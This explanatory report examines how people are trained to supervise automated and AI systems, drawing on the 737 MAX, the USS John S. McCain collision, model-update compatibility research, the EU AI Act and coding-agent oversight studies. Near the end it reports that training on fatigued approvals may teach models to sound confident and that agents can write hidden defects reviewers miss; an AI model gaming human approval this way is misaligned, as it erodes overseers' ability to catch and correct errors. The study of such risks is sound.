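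This reply is right about some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. They tested the skills they thought a person would need to check an AI's code, and the AI group still did worse. If AI becomes reliable enough at finding its own errors, people may not need those skills either. But the survey can't show that this has happened, since engineers might trust AI code because it is good or because they have stopped checking it.

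The reply is less convincing for surgery. Beane's trainees lacked practice with the robot itself, and their future patients would depend on their skill with it, so they hadn't exchanged an old skill for a new one. The Navy's officers likewise lacked practice at driving the ship, which was still part of their job.

In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane also writes that intelligent machines often require trainees and experts to master old and new methods at once. A surgeon who starts an operation with a robot may have to finish it by hand if something goes wrong. In his thesis, Beane found that patients did just as well when teams worked with a badly maintained, unreliable robot, because the staff did extra work to make up for its faults. They could do that only because they knew how the operation was supposed to go.

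A supervisor still needs an old skill if she would use it to notice a system failure, work out the cause or take over, and her employer should protect time for her to practise it. If the only safe response is to stop the system and call a specialist, she may just need to recognise the failure, but the specialist still needs somewhere to learn the skill.

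## How much retraining does a changed system need?

Even a supervisor who has kept her skills up can make serious mistakes after the system changes. Retraining can range from a written notice to a full simulator course. The right amount depends more on whether she now has to do something different, and whether her old habits will mislead her, than on how much of the system is new. Aviation has a formal method for deciding how much training a change requires, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The amount is harder to determine for AI models, because developers replace them more often and usually can't list everything that has changed.

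### The FAA's five levels

Differences training covers only what has changed between two versions of a system. For airline pilots in the United States, it must match the full initial course unless the FAA finds that parts of it are unnecessary, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025).

An FAA board compares a new aircraft with one that pilots already fly. It assigns a level from A to E to each difference that could affect safety, and that level sets the least demanding kind of training an airline may use.

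| Level | Minimum training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | A radio panel in a different place |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | A new audio system |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | A different flight management computer |
| D | Practice on a device that can simulate whole manoeuvres in real time | A speedbrake with variable positions |
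| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Some head-up displays |

Level A is for changes that are obvious and easy to adapt to, or that are harmless if the pilot forgets them or never reads the notice. At Level C, pilots have to practise, but they can learn one system or task at a time. At Level D, they have to combine several skills under realistic pressure.

The levels specify a training method, not a number of hours, so one Level B course can be much longer than another. The board also sets a separate level for testing. Level A requires no test at the time of training, while Level E normally requires a full proficiency check. None of this replaces periodic requalification.

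Two versions of an aircraft certified under the same basic design share a type rating if their differences are no greater than Level D. Level E differences can lead to a separate rating, and pilots then need a course of several weeks before they can fly the new version. Manufacturers therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep differences below Level E.

The manufacturer proposes the training levels, and the FAA then has pilots take the proposed training and tests whether it worked. This is a much better way to decide how much training pilots need than counting new features. But the method starts from a list of differences, so if the list leaves something out or describes it wrongly, pilots may get no training on it.

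### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the successor to the 737 NG. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of the training. Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements of Boeing and the FAA are harsh, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and interviews with the people who ran the programme.

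Boeing wanted NG pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and aimed for no more than 16 hours of Level B training. The FAA eventually approved a computer-based course that it estimated pilots could finish in about two hours.

The aim was reasonable in principle. If two aircraft really behave alike, pilots can safely keep their habits, and the FAA encourages manufacturers to design related aircraft with common features. But Boeing also had money at stake. In 2011, it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the two versions interchangeably. If the FAA required more than 10 hours of training, or any simulator training, Boeing would also pay for the training beyond 10 hours. The committee estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, though this includes 115 aircraft that Southwest only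 had an option to buy.

Airlines also had few simulators. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots, and Southwest had three for nearly 10,000. If each pair of pilots needed two hours and the simulators ran 20 hours a day only for this training, American would need 210 days to train everyone and Southwest about 167. The committee thought the training could take years. In 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned colleagues that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers.

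Boeing announced in July 2014 that NG pilots wouldn't need a simulator course, two years before the FAA provisionally decided on Level B. According to the committee, Boeing also decided against adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, a backup safety feature, partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement.

MCAS should have raised doubts about the goal. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test. It kept assuming that pilots would recognise the problem quickly, and left MCAS out of their manuals. NG pilots could finish the approved course and start flying the MAX without knowing the software existed.

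On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor was off by 21 degrees, and the MCAS flight-control software kept pushing the nose down in response. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board.

### Design faults and training faults

An earlier flight helps show how much difference better training could have made. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS activated too. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told them to switch off the motor that was moving the stabiliser, and they landed safely. So a crew could survive the failure without special training, but this one had help from a third pilot who wasn't busy trying to control the aircraft.

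After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent out written warnings that a false sensor reading could push the nose down. A bulletin is Level A training on the FAA's scale. Knowing about the fault wasn't enough to save the Ethiopian Airlines crew four months later. According to the Ethiopian investigators' interim report, they switched off the stabiliser motor but couldn't move the stabiliser enough by hand. The motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

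The main faults were a mixture of design and training:

| Fault | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor at a time | Design | Compare two sensors |
| MCAS kept activating after the pilots had countered it | Design | Limit how often it can act |
| The manuals didn't mention MCAS | Training | Describe it and how it fails |
| Pilots had never practised a false activation | Training | A simulator session |
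| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within seconds | Both | Test ordinary pilots and design for the slower ones |

Another problem would have undermined even a conscientious pilot's training. The MAX was supposed to warn the crew when its two angle sensors disagreed, but the warning didn't work on the more than 80% of aircraft that lacked an optional display. Boeing learned of this in 2017, yet a year later the manual it supplied to Lion Air still described the warning as working. A pilot who had studied that manual would take the lack of a warning as a sign that the sensors agreed. Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the missing warning wasn't a safety problem in itself, but the Indonesian investigators whom the committee quotes said it made the fault harder to diagnose.

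Training could have improved both crews' chances, but a design that allowed one bad sensor to cause MCAS to work against the pilots just after take-off would still have been unacceptable. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, told Congress in 2019 that the original MCAS was fatally flawed and that pilots should meet such emergencies in a simulator before they meet them with passengers on board.

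In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again that November, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once per event. Before flying it, pilots had to complete new training that included a simulator session. The redesigned MAX required more training than the original even though it was safer, which suggests that the original two hours were too few even for an MCAS that worked properly.

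Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA now also requires evaluations of new airliners to include airline pilots with varying experience, from both American and foreign carriers. That should help correct one of Boeing's mistakes, assuming that all pilots would react quickly, but it won't help if nobody tells the evaluators about a new system.

### The USS John S. McCain

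The MAX pilots didn't know that a system existed, whereas the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain knew about their steering system but didn't understand how to use it. The computerised system had touch-screen controls and let sailors steer from several stations and pass control between them.

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) describes what happened next:

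- At 5:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the sailor at the next station.
- A sailor accidentally moved the steering there as well. The helmsman found that his controls no longer worked and reported a loss of steering.
- The transfer centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left.
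- The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the sailor with the speed controls slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept driving the ship at the old speed for another 68 seconds, which turned it further left.
- The crew regained control about three minutes after the helmsman's report, but by then it was too late. At about 5:24, the McCain crossed in front of a tanker, the Alnic MC, and they collided.

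Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The steering had worked throughout, but nobody on the bridge realised that another station had control of it.

Several of the sailors who handled the steering were on loan from a cruiser, the USS Antietam, whose controls were significantly different. The Navy found that they hadn't had enough training to make up for the difference. Psychologists call it negative transfer when something a person learned on one system causes mistakes on another. Unlike a complete beginner, who knows she needs help, a borrowed helmsman looks qualified both to himself and to the officer who assigns him.

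But the loan doesn't explain everything, because other members of the bridge crew also lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer steering, as did the people responsible for training them. Even the senior officer in charge of training standards didn't properly understand the procedure. Training from the ship's own instructors might therefore have helped the borrowed sailors very little. The Navy's 2003 cut to officers' initial training is also a poor explanation for what happened at the controls, since enlisted sailors were operating them.

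The design made the mistake easier to make. The crew was steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring control by accident, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The same mistake might not have mattered in the normal computer-assisted mode.

The Navy's investigation emphasised the captain's poor judgement, including his decision not to bring a larger, more specialised team to the bridge before entering the strait. The NTSB's investigation held the Navy itself mainly responsible, because weak oversight had left the ship with insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB's explanation fits the evidence better, because a captain can't easily make up for a procedure that his own training staff don't understand.

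The NTSB recommended changes to both the system and the training. It wanted destroyers to stay in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, and the Navy to follow established design principles when it modernised the controls. It also asked for written procedures for moving control between stations, and for helmsmen to demonstrate they could do it. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

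On the FAA's scale, the difference between the two ships' steering would probably have been Level C, because sailors needed to practise one system on a realistic device and then take a test. This might have taken each sailor a few hours. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage to the destroyer at over $100 million.

### When a better AI model makes the team worse

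An engineer can usually say which part of an aircraft has changed, but retraining an AI model may change its behaviour on any case, and the developer may know only that the new model gets more cases right overall. A supervisor who has learned where the old model fails can therefore supervise the new one less well, even though it is more accurate.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it on elderly patients and makes the wrong decision for some of them.

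They measure this risk with a compatibility score:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if it works with everything that relied on the old version. Here, backward compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new model is right on 850, but the new model gets 60 of those 800 wrong. Its backward compatibility is then 740 out of 800, or 92.5%.

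| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. It can't be calculated from the accuracy figures alone, because a model that gets 850 cases right could make between 0 and 150 new errors on the 800 cases the old model got right. Its compatibility could therefore be between about 81% and 100%.

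Suppose a supervisor knows exactly which 200 cases the old model gets wrong. She decides those herself and accepts the rest, so the team makes no mistakes. If she doesn't change her habits after the update, she accepts the 60 new errors and wastes time on 110 cases that the model now gets right. The team's error rate rises from 0% to 6%, even though the model's has fallen from 20% to 15%.

Few supervisors are that good. Suppose instead that she catches a share s of the errors on cases the old model got wrong, and none of the new errors, because she doesn't expect them. The team's mistakes per 1,000 cases are then:

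- With the old model: 200 × (1 − s)
- With the new model: 90 × (1 − s) + 60

The update makes the team worse if s, the share of the old errors that the supervisor caught, is more than about 45%. A supervisor who caught a quarter of them would let through 150 mistakes before the update and about 128 after it. One who caught three-quarters would let through 50 before and about 83 after. The increase in missed mistakes would be largest for supervisors who had learned the old system best.

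### What happened in the experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game. Paid volunteers worked on an imaginary assembly line, where an AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. They could accept its answer, or give up the chance of a reward to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so someone who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, people had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

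The game lasted 150 rounds. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for three groups. In one group, Marvin still failed on the same kind of object, but less often. In another, it failed on only some of those objects, such as small blue squares, and made no new errors. In the third, it began to fail on objects that it had previously got right.

The update that introduced new errors left people doing worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version of Marvin. The update without new errors helped them. Scores in the game dropped after a disruptive update, then levelled off again as people relearned where Marvin failed.

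That recovery is probably faster than a workplace could expect. Players saw the result of every decision at once, Marvin's failures followed a simple rule, and it failed in about one round in seven even after the update. A supervisor whose system fails once in 1,000 cases would learn far less from the same number of decisions. But the players had no expertise of their own, because the researchers designed the task to isolate how people learn about the AI. A doctor might notice a strange prediction about an elderly patient even if she usually trusted the software on such patients.

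They also tested how many of a model's correct predictions survive an ordinary update. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models were always better overall, but they got only 40% to 76% of the cases the old models had got right. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a drastic change, so a typical commercial update might well preserve more correct predictions.

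Developers can improve the score by changing how they train the new model. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty:

new loss = L + λ × (L on cases the old model got right)

This makes the cases the old model got right count 1 + λ times as much as the others, so they count double when λ is 1. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility close to 100% lowered accuracy much more.

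The researchers considered retraining the users instead, but saw three obstacles. Developers may update the system too often for experts to keep taking courses, an update may change too many things to learn, and somebody has to summarise the changes in a way people can understand. They concluded that retraining and compatibility can complement each other, since people have less to relearn when an update is more compatible.

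### Later work on language models

Later research found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff and colleagues, showed that when a developer updates the model underneath a specialised application, the application can fail on some cases it used to get right, even if the new model is better overall. The paper's alternative training method reduced these new errors by up to 40%, which still left most of them.

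A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow the request to reason step by step. That isn't quite the same as losing an ability, but a supervisor who relied on the answers would have had the same problem.

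The compatibility score is harder to use with these models. It needs cases with a right answer, and a summary or a long piece of code can be good or bad in many ways. A language model may also give different answers to the same question, so an apparent new error might be due to chance. A firm would have to run each case several times to find out.

### New models and the time it takes to learn them

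Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 73 days later. By comparison, Southwest started flying the MAX nearly six years after signing its contract for the plane.

Seventy-three days would be enough for most differences courses, which teach operators how a new version differs from the one they know. A pilot can learn a whole new airliner in about five weeks, and the first 737 MAX course took an afternoon. But a course can't teach how the new system fails until somebody has found out, and supervisors can't learn this quickly on the job. If a supervisor handled 200 cases a week and the system failed in one of every 1,000, the supervisor would see about two failures on average in 73 days.

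A new release doesn't have to replace the model that a firm already uses, though. The more important date is usually when the provider withdraws the old one, and notice periods vary a lot:

| Model | Provider announced its withdrawal | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, on Anthropic's developer service | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 114 days |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |

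OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app but at that point left it available to developers who had built it into their own software. Two firms supervising the same model could therefore have had very different amounts of time to prepare for its removal, depending on how they had bought it. Even a firm that adopted Sonnet 3.7 on the day Anthropic released it had just under a year before Anthropic withdrew it.

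### Buying time for training

Firms can delay a change by pinning a version, which means setting the provider's service to keep using one exact release instead of the newest one. This gives supervisors a stable system to learn and instructors time to prepare. But the firm also keeps the old model's errors, which in the example above means 50 more wrong answers per 1,000 cases before anyone checks them. Pinning stops working when the provider withdraws the model, unless the firm runs its own copy.

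The firm can use the time to compare the two models on past cases. If the answers are yes or no, the models in the example disagree on 170 cases out of 1,000. All 60 new errors are among those 170, so an expert can find them without checking the rest. The comparison won't reveal the 90 cases that both models get wrong, but supervisors should already know about those.

Some updates will need very little training. If the new model makes no new errors, a supervisor who never hears about the change will do some unnecessary checking but won't accept any mistakes she would have caught before. Such an update meets the FAA's standard for Level A. If the new errors fall into a few obvious groups, a short lesson with examples may be enough. If the errors are hard to recognise, she will need practice.

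Suppose the firm with 50 supervisors from the earlier example has 16 weeks before the provider withdraws its model. The new errors are hard to spot, so the firm wants every supervisor to take a two-and-a-half-week practice course of 500 cases.

| Weeks | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Runs both models on 10,000 past cases, and three experts check the 1,700 disagreements |
| 4 to 5 | Builds the course |
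| 6 to 8 | Trains five supervisors |
| 9 to 16 | Those five use the new model on live cases while the others train in three groups of 15 |

The numbers in this plan are invented. It would fit within the 114 days' notice given for Sonnet 3.7, with almost no time to spare, and it takes 15 people at a time away from live work. With 15 days' notice, the firm would still be checking disagreements when the old model was retired. If it adopted every new release at 73-day intervals, it would have to start on the next model before it had finished training people on this one, so it would do better to skip some releases.

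The last two rows show a staged rollout, in which a firm first moves a small share of its work to the new model. The five early users handle 1,000 cases a week between them, so they would soon find common errors that the experts had missed, and the firm could add these errors to the course for the remaining users. The early users would be less likely to find rare errors, since one that occurs once in 10,000 cases would come up, on average, less than once in eight weeks.

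A staged rollout can also create a new problem if the firm sends, say, one case in ten to the new model at random. Every supervisor then has to deal with both versions and may not know which one produced a given answer, whereas the sailors from the Antietam knew they were on a different ship. It's safer to move whole teams at once and show the version on the screen, so that each person has only one set of failures to remember.

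## How are people trained to supervise AI systems now, and what does the law require?

Employers mostly decide how to train the people who supervise AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires supervisors of high-risk systems to have suitable competence and training, but it doesn't set a minimum number of hours or require a test. People can start supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, without taking a course. Researchers disagree about whether training could ever make people reliable at this work.

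### Supervisors of driverless cars

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee known as a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

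The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its lack of safeguards against automation complacency. Uber had recently gone from two employees in each car to one, and managers seldom reviewed recordings from the camera that faced the driver. The driver knew how to brake, so more practice at taking over would probably not have saved Herzberg.

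California's original rules for road tests of self-driving cars required companies to teach test drivers what the system could and couldn't do, with practice behind the wheel, but set no minimum hours. Germany relied on formal qualifications instead. Its 2021 law allows some cars to operate without a driver if a "technical supervisor" can switch them off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. A 2022 ordinance required this person to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, as well as training on the vehicle. An engineering degree takes at least three years but teaches very little about judging traffic through a camera.

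The two jobs also give people different amounts of practice. A safety driver has to notice errors that the car may not report. Remote staff at a driverless taxi service mostly respond to help requests from stopped cars, so they practice regularly and know when to pay attention. A good record at remote assistance is therefore weak evidence that someone would make a good safety driver.

### Pilots who command autonomous aircraft

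The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters and choose some of their own manoeuvres. In an article for War on the Rocks, a defence website, a test pilot describes supervising one. On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and speed and stay inside an area on a map. When it made an inappropriate turn, the pilot ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance.

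The pilot could also call on an expert in the system throughout the test, but combat crews won't have such controlled conditions. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft. The pilot, who has reviewed them, says no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether an agent that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken". Until somebody writes that guidance, instructors have little to base a course on.

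In the pilot's example, a patrol area loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, while the software might cut across the area to cover more ground, which could be a good idea or a fault. The pilot wants a manual that applies to any aircraft with the same software, rates tasks by how hard they are for the software, expresses the risks as probabilities, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare.

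Probabilities would help, because the right response to a surprise depends on the stakes. Suppose p is the chance that the surprising behaviour is a fault, C is the harm it would then cause, and B is the benefit the operator would lose by overriding a good decision. The operator should override if:

p > B / (B + C)

If C and B are equal, she should override when a fault is more likely than not. If a fault could cause a collision 100 times as bad as losing the benefit, she should override whenever p is above about 1%. The pilot's general advice to expect surprises and judge them on their merits therefore suits a patrol in empty sky better than a turn towards another aircraft.

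Estimating p is harder because operators can learn to do it only from surprising decisions whose outcomes they later find out, and a new aircraft has produced few of those.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, relaxed one of the Act's training duties and postponed the others.

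Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that every person reaches a certain level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, so a company can comply by making a proper effort even if some employees learn little. By contrast, a candidate for a reactor operator's licence has to pass an examination, however good the training course was.

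Article 14 describes what supervisors of high-risk systems must be able to do. In the current text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a system in a way that enables supervisors to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
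- intervene, or stop it safely

The list is a rule about how providers design and supply systems, though it would also make a reasonable outline for a course. Providers must make oversight possible, but nobody has to show that a particular supervisor can do any of the things listed. The Act also requires each ability only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14's requirement on automation bias is probably too weak to change how people behave. In the Berlin spacecraft experiment, most of the students who had only a warning about the diagnostic aid still overlooked its first failure, even though they were aware of the risk in the sense the article seems to mean.

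Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Separate checks matter because a second person who has already seen the first one's answer is less likely to catch a mistake. The law can exempt police, border control, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

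Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the text from before the July amendment. Deployers are free to organise their own resources for this. Authority matters because a trained supervisor who needs a manager's permission to stop a system may notice a failure in time and still be unable to prevent the harm.

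The high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, says the amendment delayed them by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. That gives the following dates:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | Already applies, in its revised form |
| Articles 14 and 26, Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
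| Articles 14 and 26, Annex I products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications has more than a year before the Act requires it to assign a trained supervisor.

### Guidance on training and tests

Technical standards could make these duties more specific. European standards bodies have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to human oversight, which it planned to update after the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus.

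The guide recommends that organisations train everyone who interacts with a high-risk system. The training should cover how the developers designed the system to comply with the Act, how to use the monitoring displays, and how the organisation manages risks. AESIA also says people need training in the work that the system supports. In its insulin pump example, the organisation would need staff who understand the medical treatment as well as the software.

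The guide also recommends evaluating whether people have absorbed their training on high-risk systems. But its advice on training plans doesn't specify a number of hours or a pass mark, so an employer could comply by giving a ten-question quiz.

AESIA's most useful suggestion is a forced error mode, in which the system is set to give wrong output to test whether people trust it too much. This resembles the practice that worked in Berlin much more than a quiz does. For the insulin pump, an instructor might have the system recommend a dangerous dose in a simulation and see whether the doctor rejects it. The Berlin results suggest that the instructor should also include a case where the pump fails to raise an alarm, because practice with one kind of failure did little to prepare people for the other.

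### How experience changes the way people supervise agents

Most of the data on how people supervise AI at work comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking and could interrupt it while it worked.

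| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks users supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent.

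That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A new user who rejects a bad command at the permission prompt has no need to interrupt later. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample that Anthropic had its own model classify, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier, which might explain part of the change.

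A later experiment tested whether people notice dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

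If reviewers were that poor in real work and made their mistakes independently, it would take five of them to catch half of the dangerous commands:

1 − (1 − 0.136)^5 ≈ 52%

Real users may do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people over time. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to want manual review to look bad. Even so, the fall is large and fits earlier research on vigilance.

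Ordinary use shows a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of them will have changed their minds about what they wanted, but people seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones. A course for supervisors of coding agents would probably achieve more by teaching them to examine plans than by telling them to read every prompt carefully.

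Careful people can also check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code with defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

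Suppose an agent writes a program that adds up invoices but wrongly ignores refunds. A supervisor who tests it on ten ordinary invoices gets ten correct totals, and testing another hundred would not reveal the error. To find it, she needs to think of testing a refund. Training should teach supervisors to ask what would go wrong if the code were faulty and which test would reveal it. An employer who counted how many tests each supervisor ran would not learn whether those tests could catch such errors.

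### Three months of supervising a learning assistant

Some supervisors review an AI system's conversations after they have taken place. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and the tutors read anonymised conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. They had to review at least five conversations a week alongside their teaching.

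Despite more practice, only one tutor's sense of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, and some tutors' fell. The tutors couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them change the assistant.

In week 9, the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to make it explain less and give away less in its hints. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, and receive feedback on their comments. Seven of the eight tutors then reported more mastery, and the eighth reported no change. The researchers made these changes at the same time, so the study can't show which one helped.

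The tutors knew statistics, but they also lacked a shared standard for how much help the assistant should give a student. One tutor realised they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Somebody has to define what counts as an error before an instructor can train people to catch errors. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the system's provider has to make that decision, and that a better interface can't replace it.

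Mastery here means how capable the tutors felt. The study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they found, and eight people are too few to tell us much about supervisors in general. But it does show that people can work for three months without the feedback they need to learn from experience. An employer who counted those months as training would overestimate what the tutors had learned.

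### Can people do this work at all?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, gives the most pessimistic answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies assign to them. He thinks the policies also do harm, because a government can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human supervisor. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it.

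On Green's view, an agency can't assume that some amount of training will be enough. It would have to train a group of supervisors, give them realistic cases with known errors, and measure how many of the errors they catch. If supervisors caught 60% of the errors after the best course the agency could afford, and safety required 95%, the agency would have to find another safeguard or give up the system.

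*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) puts more of the blame on how companies design and use AI agents, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to do her own work while approving its actions, checking its results and anticipating harm. The agent produces plans and other output faster than she can read them, so she starts approving by habit. She also gets less practice at the work itself.

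They also describe how this could make the AI worse. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training may teach the model to sound confident, which makes the next supervisor's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several kinds of training for people already doing the job. Supervisors would regularly do the underlying work without AI, learn which errors to expect and how to check claims against outside evidence, and practise noticing when their own attention slips. Employers would also plant known errors, and give people who miss them a break, different work or more training. On this view, supervisors need training for as long as they do the job, as reactor operators do.

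This position paper doesn't test the programme it recommends. The evidence also doesn't fully support its claim that oversight itself wears people down. Much of that evidence comes from self-reports and from studies of AI use in general, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether professionals lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff.

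Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections:

- People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's data give the objection some support, since experienced users do find a different way to supervise. But in the experiment with dangerous commands, people seemed to adapt to frequent prompts by no longer reading them.
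- Better explanations and records might solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong.
- Better-behaved AI might make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety policies rely on oversight now.

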